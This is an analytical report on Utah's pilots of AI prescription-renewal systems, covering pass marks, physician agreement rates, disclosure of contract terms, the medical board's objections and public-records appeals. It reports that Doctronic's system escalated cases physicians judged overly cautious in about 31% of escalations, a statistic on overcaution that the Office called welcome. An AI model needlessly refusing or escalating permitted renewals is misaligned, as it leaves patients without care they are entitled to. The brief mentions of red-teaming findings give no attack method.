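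The first 250 cases can show even less than that about the AI system, because a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. An absence of harm therefore reflects the system and the physician together. It is more informative to ask what would have happened if the decisions that physicians rejected had gone ahead. Doctronic did this analysis in its pilot and gave it to the Office. It rated the reported cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", using a published scale.

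Nolla's pilot has a lower pass mark for agreement but adds a second condition that I think is just as important for safety: -- 

no missed hard stops, the situations in which the system must block a request or hand it to a human. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before a company can apply for lighter review. On 250 cases, 95% would allow 12 disagreements, three times as many as Legion's mark. But an average agreement rate treats a missed pregnancy like any other disagreement, while under Nolla's terms a single one holds the pilot back. Two independent physicians also have to approve every prescription in the first stage.

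### Do Doctronic's early results pass?

In May 2026, the Office published a datasheet on the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the main figures:

- The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician.
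- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
- After a second physician had looked at those queries, at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.
- Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

The signed agreement sets no pass mark for these figures. The Office has since amended the agreement, and its FAQ describes two changes, a new rule for leaving phase one and the removal of butalbital and flecainide from the formulary, but no pass mark. The amended text could contain one that the FAQ leaves out, because the Office also writes that a company must meet the benchmarks in its agreement before it advances. Readers cannot tell from the terms the Office has described whether 91% is a pass.

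Doctronic's 91% agreement would fall below the pass marks for two other pilots, Legion (98%) and Nolla (95%), while its 97% would meet only Nolla's. In a sample of 250 recommended renewals, 91% agreement would mean about 22 disagreements and 97% about seven or eight, compared with Legion's limit of four.

The comparison is a bit unfair to Doctronic, whose system handles nearly 200 drugs for conditions such as asthma and glaucoma, while Legion's will handle only maintenance psychiatric drugs. In its summary of Legion's terms, the Office does not explain whether a physician's request for a laboratory result counts as a disagreement. This makes the pass mark unclear, because a physician who asks for a result has not necessarily concluded that the renewal is wrong.

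The 91% figure is the better one to compare with a pass mark based on a single reviewer. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and queried nine, and the second physician approved about six of the nine. Fierce Healthcare describes a process in which only the queried cases went to a second physician, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91 approvals and queried 5% of them, both doctors would have approved about 86 of the 100.

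The 97% is still informative, because it means that physicians disagreed with each other about most of the queried cases, so many of those cases were probably judgement calls. In its slides for the medical board, Utah makes the stronger claim that reviewers agree with the AI system as often as they agree with each other. That would be a good reason not to demand 98%, but readers cannot check the claim because the slides don't show how often physicians agreed with each other.

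Combining approvals and escalations gives an overall agreement rate of about 85% (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). In about 9% of all requests, the physician thought the system had been too cautious. The disagreements that matter more for safety were in about 6% of requests, or one in 15, where the system would have renewed a prescription but the first physician wanted to know more.

According to TechTarget, the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the published agreement rate will describe an earlier version of the system, and physicians will have to measure agreement again.

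Neither news account gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 96% for the 91% figure, and from about 91% to 99% for the 97% figure. Doctronic's monthly reports to the Office must include the number of requests the system accepts and denies, so the Office has the figures readers need.

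The results also come from Doctronic's own physicians. The Office has started an independent review, which could show that these physicians are too lenient or too strict.

### The new rule for leaving phase one

According to the Office's FAQ, the original rule allowed the pilot to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office still has to approve each advance.

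The new rule is an improvement. A total of 250 prescriptions across 192 drugs averages 1.3 per drug. Under the old rule, the system could have reached that total mostly on blood-pressure tablets and antidepressants, then started renewing blood thinners without prior review after a physician had seen only a few blood-thinner cases. Now blood thinners stay under prior review until their own group reaches 250 prescriptions.

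The FAQ does not define the groups. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If those are the groups, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole formulary left phase one. Rarely used groups might never leave phase one during the pilot, which would be reasonable given how little anyone would know about them.

But 250 is only a count. Under the rule as publicly described, a company could reach it with 99% agreement or with 80%. The Office may prefer to use its judgement because this was the first pilot of its kind, nobody knew how often physicians would disagree with each other, and a fixed percentage would treat a missing laboratory result like a dangerous drug interaction. If it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the Office has held the company to a standard or chosen one after seeing the results.

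Readers who relied on news coverage would also have got a different picture of the phases from those who read the contract:

- Schedule B counts 250 patients, while the Office's FAQ counts 250 prescriptions. One patient can account for several prescriptions, and Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many come back for a second or third.
- Around the time of the launch, MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* already described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, which is close to the amended rule and not what Schedule B provides.
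- Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians would check a 10% sample in phase two. Under Schedule B, they review every decision for 1,000 patients.

The last difference, in how many cases physicians review, matters most. If they review 1,000 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but if they review only 100 of those cases and find none, it could be as high as 3%. The Office's list of contract changes does not include a smaller review in phase two, so the report may be wrong, but only the full amended agreement could confirm that.

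### What is public for each pilot

In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that its *Authorized AI Pilots* page lists each pilot's signing date, term and regulatory relief, with a link to the agreement. The Office also writes there that it publishes the agreed benchmarks "so the standard is available to the public", and promises that every formulary appears in full in the signed agreement.

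The Office has signed agreements for at least seven pilots. The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement* reported the first, with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* also lists Dentacor, whose system helps diagnose certain dental conditions. Doctronic and Legion followed. In October 2026, Utah added the three pilots described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026): Nolla's for acne, August AI's for prescription renewals and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor therapy.

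In the table, "none stated" means the Office gives no figure or document in its FAQ or public summaries. An individual agreement may contain more.

| Pilot | Agreement | Proposal | Pass marks | Results and reports | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Linked, according to the Office | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Dentacor | Linked, according to the Office | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
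| Doctronic | Public, with formulary | Public, as Schedule B | None in the signed agreement or in the Office's account of the amendment | Status update and five-month datasheet; monthly reports go to the Office | One-sentence account of a red-teaming report; independent review under way |
| Legion Health | Linked, according to the Office, which also published a summary | None stated | Above 98% on 250 requests, then above 99% on 1,000 | No results yet; monthly reports will go to the Office | None stated |
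| August AI | Linked, according to the Office | None stated | None stated | Monthly reports go to the Office | Planned for clinical pilots generally |
| Nolla Health | Public | Part of the agreement, as Schedule B | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Monthly and quarterly reports go to the Office | Agreement allows vetted auditors to receive data |
| Expect Fitness | Linked, according to the Office | None stated | None stated | Monthly and quarterly reports go to the Office | Planned for clinical pilots generally |

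The missing pass marks may matter more for the newer pilots than they did for Doctronic's. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reported that the three October pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Nolla's system also starts new treatments, while the renewal pilots only continue treatments a clinician has already chosen.

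### Summaries in place of reports

Doctronic's contract requires each monthly report to include the number of renewals the system accepts and denies, the agreement rate for each, user complaints, observations from the company's physicians, and excerpts from a random sample of cases with personal details removed. The public gets much less from the Office, whose web page for the pilot has a section for report summaries and a status update from about three months after the launch.

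The status update is fairly candid. By then, the Office had received two monthly reports and judged them "in substantial compliance" with the contract. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock access and support in several languages, was still only anecdotal.

The update also disclosed that the Office and Doctronic had agreed to change the scope of the data. Core safety measures would come first, and economic and public-health outcomes, including effects on particular groups of patients, would come later. That order is sensible, but the update does not list which of the contract's reporting items the company could postpone, so someone comparing the reports with the contract could not tell whether a missing item was a breach or an agreed delay.

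Privacy is a decent reason to publish summaries instead of full reports. Even without a name, an excerpt about a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses could identify that person in a small town. Case counts and agreement rates for a whole pilot pose little of that risk, and publishing them would let outsiders do the calculations above themselves.

The Office's account of the red-teaming report is even shorter. A third party found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", and the Office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. The status update omits the testers' names, the number of attacks they tried and the number that worked. The Office has good reason to withhold instructions for tricking the system into renewing a drug, at least until the company has fixed the problem. But the numbers of attempts and successes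 would be of little use to an attacker, and they would help a pharmacist decide how much to trust the system.

Outside evaluation is becoming a bigger part of the programme. In October 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships with third-party evaluators along with the new pilots. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back. Nolla's agreement lets auditors vetted by the Office receive data on individual cases without patients' identities. In the FAQ, the Office describes these evaluators as a way to verify companies' claims independently, but it does not promise to publish their findings.

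The Office has published some of its own reasoning, including the memorandum on health records and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). In that response, the state declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every decision.

### The position at the end of 2026

Doctronic's contract ran for 12 months from signature, so its first term ended around 24 October 2026. More than a month of that term passed before any patient could renew a prescription. Nolla's 12 months start only when its system becomes available to customers, which gives the Office a full year of evidence.

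In the FAQ, the Office said it had yet to decide whether to continue the Doctronic pilot, which would not renew automatically. Doctronic's contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the company had to request at least 30 days before the term ended, but the FAQ allows up to two extensions. It is unclear whether the Office granted one. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* offers renewals of 190 medicines, which matches the original 192 minus the two that the Office removed, but the page has no date that would show whether the pilot was extended.

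On 2 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that Legion had not yet begun its pilot but planned to start before the end of the year.

The Office's annual report to the legislature, which the Office describes as a public document, was due before 30 November. It must cover the Office's findings, the agreements in place and any recommended legislation, so it should show whether Doctronic's agreement is still in force. If the agreement expired in October, Doctronic also owed the Office its final report by about 23 November. If the Office extended the agreement, the extended version is the first place to look for a pass mark.

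## What changed once outsiders could read the safety terms?

In 2026, the Office took flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off Doctronic's formulary after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it. This is the clearest case of outside readers changing the terms of a Utah pilot. Several other changes followed outside criticism, but it is harder to tell what caused them, and the Office was already tightening some terms on its own.

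### How the medical board found out

In Schedule B of the contract that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, Doctronic promised to share its benchmarking results with the state medical board and described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and write suitable policies. But the board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues heard about the January launch from the news, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

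The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 March list the Office's director, Zach Boyd, as a guest. The state later said that Boyd explained the pilot's safeguards to the board and told it that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. The minutes list only six of the board's 14 members as present.

A month later, on 20 April, 11 board members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all proposals before launch.

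The letter does not seem to draw much on the contract. It dates the agreement to 6 January, the day of the announcement, although the parties had signed in October. Its two quotations about the system match the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot. It also doesn't mention that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

The state relied on that fact when it refused the next day. The heads of the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL) and the Office (OAIP) wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to look at pilot data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists to review them.

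They also objected in a footnote that such letters "may only come out of public meetings". Utah's open-meetings law requires public bodies to deliberate and act in public, and the board had apparently agreed on its letter privately. The objection has some merit, since people who want to know how a company got its contract should also want to know how a licensing board reached its position. But it doesn't affect whether the board was right about the pilot.

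The board dealt with the procedural problem at its next meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May, members heard a briefing on the open-meetings law and its exception for emergencies, then voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record. Two of the three members who had not signed the letter, both public members rather than clinicians, attended and explained why they had not signed. The board also voted unanimously to hold a separate meeting with the Office about the pilots.

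The pilot was never suspended, but the board gained a place in the review process. The board set up an AI working group in 2026, and the Office now takes clinical proposals to that group before approving them. The dispute probably contributed a lot to this change. However, the board did not need the full contract to complain that nobody had consulted it, because the January announcement had given it enough information.

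### What academic reviewers noticed

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published a more detailed critique, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum* on the day of the March board meeting. Mello took the problem behind the pilot seriously. Many patients struggle to see a doctor for a renewal, doctors often do the work unpaid, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Mello concluded that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

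Mello gave the contract credit for the early physician review, the handover of complex cases, the disclosure to patients that they are dealing with AI, and a ban on using their data for other purposes. The criticisms were just as specific:

- There was little evidence from before launch of how well the system performed.
- Nobody had planned an independent evaluation after launch.
- Nobody had planned to publish the findings of Doctronic's own evaluation.
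- Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, which left it unclear who would answer for an error.
- Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care, and an automatic renewal removes that opportunity.

The second and third points depended on access to the whole contract. Readers can learn from a summary which safeguards exist, but they need the full text to establish that one is missing. The fourth point required comparing the contract, which leaves patients' legal remedies against Doctronic intact, with the company's terms of service, in which Doctronic told patients something different.

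The state had promised more about publication than the contract required. In its May memorandum, the Office wrote that the findings would be public, citing its January news release, and it published five months of results the same month. However, the state could drop a promise made in a news release more easily than a contract term.

Two other academic reviews appeared that spring, by Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and by Aaron and Robertson in *JAMA*. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites Gerke and colleagues in its letter supporting the board to argue that monitoring treatment, adjusting doses and reassessing patients are core medical work better left to licensed professionals. It cites both Gerke and Mello to argue that an autonomous prescribing system is probably a medical device that needs federal scrutiny. If so, better terms in a state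 contract would not remove the need for that scrutiny.

Public Citizen cites Aaron and Robertson on the lack of independent evidence. Companies had relied on simulations, papers by their own staff and comparisons in settings unlike those where they were now using the systems. The urgent-care study in Doctronic's published proposal fits this description.

Some of the outside scrutiny did not depend on documents. Security researchers found flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot, though the Utah pilot has some separate safeguards (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) and its Utah chapter wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and physician oversight.

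### The May memorandum

On 6 May, a little over two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued its memorandum on the pilot. Most of it deals with critics' complaint that Doctronic works without the patient's full health record. The system gets data from Surescripts on which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but a health record might also show that a patient's kidneys are getting worse or that a specialist stopped a drug last month.

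The Office considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
- **Option B** would have Doctronic recommend one of those two things on the first or second visit. Patients could decline, and the company would record why.
- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

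The Office recommended B, partly because of concerns about access. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the patients the pilot is supposed to help. The Office also pointed out that other renewals often happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give an emergency refill based on what the pharmacy has on file. These are fair points, although the Office conceded that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least sees the patient and because missing information matters most in treating chronic disease.

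The Office's other argument is weaker. It wrote that a full record would add little because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which it would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, the Office describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the formulary, and proposes requiring Doctronic to have current laboratory results before renewing certain blood thinners. Anyone can find this inconsistency by comparing the memorandum with the formulary, because the Office published both.

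The rest of the memorandum turns to particular drugs. The Office credits "public commentary" by members of the medical and pharmacy boards for raising the concerns, and says it developed the following proposals in consultation with clinical experts:

- Flecainide should come off the formulary, and so should similar drugs for irregular heartbeats.
- Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system should ask about signs of bleeding, including bleeding in the brain, about new drugs that interact with them, and about recent or planned procedures. A yes to any question should send the case to a physician. The first renewal should last 30 days, a physician should see the patient at around day 90, and physicians should review the case twice a year after that.
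- The system should never renew a short, tapering course of a steroid such as prednisone. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every three months from then on.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.

These rules are far more precise than Doctronic's proposal, which doesn't state its thresholds. For example, a patient could tell whether the system had asked about bleeding.

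The Office also wanted changes to Doctronic's terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship, and they capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, and to stop applying the other two provisions to AI renewals. It reasoned that the company was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

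Mello had raised the liability problem seven weeks earlier, but the memorandum does not cite Mello's article and describes the Office as having reviewed the terms itself. The article may have prompted that review, or the Office may have found the problem independently.

### Which changes took effect

Recommendations in a memorandum are not yet terms of the pilot, but two later documents help show what happened to the proposals. The State of Utah's undated slide deck for the medical board lists "pilot enhancements", and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ describes the changes to Doctronic's contract.

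| Change | Who had raised it in public | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove flecainide | Members of the medical and pharmacy boards | In effect |
| Remove butalbital, a headache drug | Nobody the Office has named | In effect |
| New rules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone | Members of the two boards | Unclear; the slides mention "clarification of process on certain drugs" |
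| Encourage patients to share health records | Critics of the pilot | Apparently adopted in some form; the slides list improved requirements |
| Delete the malpractice disclaimer | Mello | Apparently adopted in some form; the FAQ says companies may not broadly disclaim liability |
| Have a third party check the results | Mello | Under way |
| Move each group of drugs to phase two separately | Nobody the Office has named | In effect |
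| Show proposals to the medical board before approval | The medical board | In effect, through the working group |

Flecainide is the best-documented case. The drug was on the published formulary, and board members objected to it. The Office cited their objections when it proposed removing the drug, and the FAQ confirms the removal. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that the state had removed several medications in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats.

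Blood thinners, however, were still among the 190 drugs on the list when the Inquirer spoke to Smith. He was worried about blood thinners because a patient who develops a stomach ulcer can bleed dangerously. The new screening rules were meant to deal with that risk, but the FAQ does not include them among the changes to the contract.

The recommended safeguards could still be in force. Under the contract, the Office's director can approve amendments to the proposal in writing, and the memorandum called only for documentation that Doctronic had put the safeguards in place. That documentation could be in the Office's files. If so, the company may be following the recommendation the public has read, but a patient on apixaban cannot find out whether the questions about bleeding are mandatory.

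### Would private review have been enough?

The state's main defence is that doctors and pharmacists improved the pilot before outsiders could read about it. According to the memorandum, several Utah-licensed clinicians reviewed the formulary and recommended removing additional drugs they considered too risky, and the Office and Doctronic removed them before launch. The Department of Commerce's letter to the board describes a large number of suggested changes, many of which were included in the pilot.

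The private reviewers may well have prevented more harm than all the public critics, because they worked before any patient could use the system, whereas the board members' comments came months later. Outsiders can read the 192 entries that survived, but they cannot tell what the reviewers removed or how much their review achieved, because the state has not published the earlier formulary or the reviewers' comments.

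The private reviewers also left flecainide on the list. They may have discussed it and accepted the risk, or they may have missed it. The Office changed its mind after a second group of clinicians looked at the same list, so the public comments seem to have added something that the first review had not.

It is less clear that the comments had to be public. The Office could have sent the formulary to the medical and pharmacy boards in confidence in October 2025, and someone would probably have raised flecainide then. The memorandum's source for the board members' concerns is an April 2026 article in *From Exits to Outcomes* about emails, so some of the "public commentary" may have started as private correspondence. A reasonable conclusion is that the formulary needed more readers and got them through publication.

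Publication has one advantage over a longer list of private reviewers, which is that the Office does not choose who reads the document. The Office had not thought to involve the medical board at all, and an agency that forgets to consult somebody will also leave them off a list of confidential reviewers.

Some of the changes may have other explanations. The Office was receiving monthly reports and analyses of each disagreement between the AI system and physicians, which could have led it to remove butalbital or to stop counting all drugs together. The state also approved Legion's pilot in March, before the board wrote its letter. If that agreement included Legion's pass marks from the beginning, the Office had already started to set firmer standards than it had for Doctronic. Its own experience or the publicity since January may have prompted this.

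Even the flecainide case shows only that the written terms changed, not whether fewer patients were injured. A physician was checking every renewal in phase one, so removing the drug may not have prevented any bad prescriptions then. The removal would matter more in the later phases. One drawback is that patients who take flecainide now have to renew it elsewhere. Nobody can measure how much safer publication made the pilot, because there is only one pilot and no similar one with unpublished terms to compare it with.

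Specific criticism had more effect than general criticism. The state took no more than a day to reject the request to suspend the whole pilot, but it acted on objections to a named drug and, apparently, to a clause in the terms of service. This is partly because small changes are easier to accept. But critics can request them only if they can see the details. Where Doctronic's documents gave no details, as with the pass marks, no public standard has emerged.

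### What the outside evaluators add

The state announced third-party evaluators on 5 October 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. They will vet new proposals, audit the decision records of running pilots and test whether the safeguards work.

This largely answers Mello's complaint about independent evaluation. Someone who reads Doctronic's contract can see that physicians must measure the agreement rate, but cannot check whether they did so properly. An auditor with the decision records can look for cases where the system should have called a physician and did not, including cases that the company's own doctors missed.

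Earlier vetting should also help. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before Doctronic's launch, and that the state was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith". An evaluator who tests the next company's system before approval could supply some of that evidence.

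Evaluators are not a substitute for public readers, though. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells applicants that it may share their materials with evaluators, licensing boards and clinical reviewers while treating them as protected records. An evaluator could therefore find a serious weakness in a proposal, and the company could fix it or the Office could decide it was acceptable, without the public finding out.

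The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also chooses its evaluators from a fairly small group of organisations, which includes University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Its *Clinical AI Advisory Network* page lists 21 people who advise on proposals, eight of whom have positions at the University of Utah or Intermountain. An organisation's staff could therefore advise the Office to approve a pilot that their colleagues later evaluate. This overlap is hard to avoid in a state with few large health systems, and the advisers are probably well qualified.

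Mello is now on the same network, so one of the pilot's best-informed critics can suggest safeguards before the parties sign, which is better than pointing out gaps in a journal article two months after the announcement. But if the Office asks network members for the same confidentiality as its volunteer reviewers, Mello would be less free to write about a proposal while the Office is still considering it. Other people will have to read the published contracts with the same care, including the parts that nobody has hired an evaluator to check, because an auditor measuring agreement rates has little reason to read a company's terms of service.

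## Can a records request produce a withheld standard before the pilot ends?

Someone who finds a gap in a published pilot agreement can use GRAMA to ask for the missing document. If the Office accepts that the document is public, the requester should have it in about two weeks. If the company has claimed confidentiality and contests disclosure at every stage, the answer could easily come after a 12-month pilot has ended.

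One such document is the full text of Doctronic's amended contract, which may or may not contain a pass mark.

### Writing the request

The requester writes to the agency that keeps the record and gives a name and contact details. The request must identify the record "with reasonable specificity", in the words of the Utah Code's *Requests* (2011).

"What agreement rate does Doctronic have to reach?" is a sensible question but a poor request, because an agency does not have to write or summarise anything to answer it. "Everything about the safety of Doctronic's system" has the opposite problem, since the search would be slow and possibly expensive. A better request would ask for:

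- every amendment to the agreement since October 2025, with the current version of each schedule
- every written approval by the Office's director of a change to Doctronic's proposal
- any document that sets out what results a group of medicines needs before it can leave phase one

The first two items are easy to find, because the Office has confirmed that it amended the contract and the contract provides for written approvals. The third is a guess, so the Office may find nothing even after the reasonable search that the Utah Code requires.

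It also helps to ask for the parts of each document that the Office can release, even though it has to separate them anyway. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy sent to four federal agencies, is a useful model. The group asked any agency that thought it couldn't separate the secret parts of a document to say what proportion was secret and how it was spread through the document. The group relied on federal case law, so a Utah agency might not have to answer, but an agency that has to consider the question is less likely to withhold 40 pages because of two secret paragraphs.

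Cost shouldn't be a major obstacle for a narrow request. Under the Utah Code, inspection is free, and an agency generally cannot charge for the time it spends deciding whether a record is public. It can charge for copies and some staff time, and it can ask for payment in advance if it expects fees to exceed $50. The law encourages agencies to waive fees when release mainly benefits the public, and a requester can appeal if the agency unreasonably refuses a waiver.

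A requester can also get a protected record without arguing about its classification. An agency must give the record to anyone who has a recent notarised release from everyone whose interests the classification protects. A hospital considering whether to work with Doctronic could ask the company for a release and take it to the Office. The company can refuse, but it has some reason to agree if it wants the hospital's business. Legislators have a stronger option, because the agency must also hand over a protected record in response to a legislative subpoena.

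According to Ballotpedia's *Utah FOIA procedures*, the agency has 10 business days to respond, or five in some cases. It can set a later date if it claims extraordinary circumstances, and the requester can challenge that claim. If the agency doesn't answer by the deadline, the requester can treat the request as denied and appeal.

### What happens after a refusal

The first appeal goes to the agency's chief administrative officer, who can delegate it. The requester has 30 days to file. In the 2024 text of the rules from the Utah Legislature, a company's confidentiality claim adds several steps:

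1. The officer notifies the company of the appeal within three business days. The requester gets notice of the company's claim and the schedule.
2. The company has seven business days to send further support for its claim.
3. The officer decides within 12 business days after the notice to the company went out. Without a claim, the limit is 10 business days, or five if the requester shows that a quick decision benefits the public.

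If the officer misses the deadline, the refusal stands. This gives a busy agency little incentive to write a decision, but the requester can at least move on to the next stage.

If the requester receives no notice of a claim in step one, there may not be one, and the Office would then need a different reason to withhold the record.

Under the Utah Code's *§ 63G-2-402* (2026), a requester who loses the internal appeal can appeal to the director of the Government Records Office, go straight to a state district court, or try mediation. The Government Records Office hears records appeals from across the state and has no connection with the Office that runs the AI pilots. Mediation pauses the deadline for the next appeal but not the pilot.

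The Utah Code's *Appeals to the director of the Government Records Office* (2025) then gives the requester 30 days to appeal. The records director normally holds a hearing between 16 and 64 days after the appeal is filed, or sooner if there is a good reason, and issues an order within seven business days of the hearing. The requester loses the appeal if the director has not decided it within 73 days of filing.

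The records director reviews the dispute without deferring to the agency's decision and may read the disputed record in private. The company can ask to intervene and argue its side. The requester must argue without seeing the record and cannot demand other documents from the agency to build a case, although the records director can subpoena necessary evidence.

An early loss could also keep later requesters from getting a hearing. The records director may refuse to hold one if an earlier hearing found that the same agency had properly classified the same series of records. If the Office treated all pilot applications as one series and won a case about one of them, someone asking for a different company's pass mark might be refused a hearing. That would be a poor use of the rule, because one company's proposal may contain real trade secrets while another's contains mostly safety limits. The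 later requester could still go to court.

### Can a protected record still come out in the public interest?

Yes, because the records director can order the release of a properly protected record if the public interest in access is at least as great as the interest in keeping it closed. An early version of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 277*, the 2025 reform, would have removed what it called "subjective balancing test provisions", but the enacted law kept this balancing test and gave the records director the power to apply it.

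The agency's head can apply a similar test before any appeal, and a court can do so afterwards. In each case, the test favours release if the competing interests are equal. The records director must read the disputed record before weighing the interests, so an agency cannot win at that point by describing the record only in general terms.

For a company's commercial information, though, the power is less useful than it seems, because that information qualifies for protection only after a similar comparison. The second comparison will normally also favor withholding it, unless something has changed since the first. For instance, an injury to a patient could make a handover rule much more important to the public than it was when the Office classified the proposal.

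The records director's power to order release matters more for trade secrets, because the test for classifying them does not weigh the public interest. Suppose Doctronic showed that its full set of escalation thresholds was a trade secret. The director could accept this and still order the Office to release the thresholds for blood thinners, on the grounds that patients and pharmacists need them.

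A successful request may come with conditions, because the records director must consider limiting how the requester uses and shares a protected business record when ordering its release. A researcher might be allowed to check a pass mark but not publish it. This could be a fair compromise for a detailed system design, but a safety standard is of little use to patients if only one researcher knows it.

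### Why the record stays closed during the appeals

A record with a confidentiality claim normally stays closed until the appeals are over, even after an order to release it. Under the Utah Code, a party that disagrees with the records director can also file a notice of intent to appeal and doesn't have to comply in the meantime. An agency that neither complies nor files a notice can face a penalty of up to $500 a day.

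The reason is that nobody can undo a disclosure. If the Office published a company's system design and a court later ruled it a trade secret, competitors would already have it. A delay usually only makes the requester wait.

That reasoning works well for most commercial records but badly for the safety standard of a short pilot. A patient who wants to know when the system should have called a doctor needs the answer while using the system. By the time a court orders release, the patient may already have taken the drug, which the court cannot undo. Utah's rule treats only the company's loss as irreversible, even when the patient's is too.

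A requester can limit the delay by separating the company's claims early. If the company objects only to releasing the description of its software, the requester can drop that part and ask for the exclusions and pass marks immediately. The company would then have to allow their release or defend a much less plausible claim for withholding them.

### The timetable in days

The table shows the timeline for a request filed on the first day of a 12-month pilot, assuming day 1 is a Monday, there are no public holidays, and the requester files each appeal on the next working day. The Office refuses the request in both cases, and the records director eventually orders release.

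| Step | Fast case | Contested case |
|---|---|---|
| The requester files the request | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| The Office refuses | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| The requester files the internal appeal | Day 16 | Day 16 |
| The chief administrative officer upholds the refusal | Day 32 | Day 37 |
| The requester appeals to the records director | Day 33 | Day 38 |
| The records director holds a hearing | Day 50 | Day 102 |
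| The records director orders release | Day 59 | Day 111 |
| The record opens, or the case goes to court | Day 59, if the company has given up its claim | Court petition by day 141 |
| A court rules | Not needed | Day 506, if the court takes a year |

In the fast case, the requester gets the record with about ten months of the pilot left. If the company contests the release with the records director but decides not to go to court, the Office may still have to wait until the 30-day period for filing a petition ends, which would move the release to day 89.

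In the contested case, the court has 224 days to rule before the pilot ends on day 365. The law requires it to decide "at the earliest practical opportunity" but sets no deadline. If the court took a year, which is only an assumption, it would rule more than four months after the pilot ended, and the losing side might appeal again. A requester who took the full 30 days to prepare each of the two appeals would add about two months to either timetable.

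Going straight to court after the internal refusal would avoid the wait for a hearing, so it could be the better choice when the company is certain to litigate anyway. Appealing to the records director is probably better when nobody knows how hard the company will fight, because a requester can do that without paying for a lawsuit.

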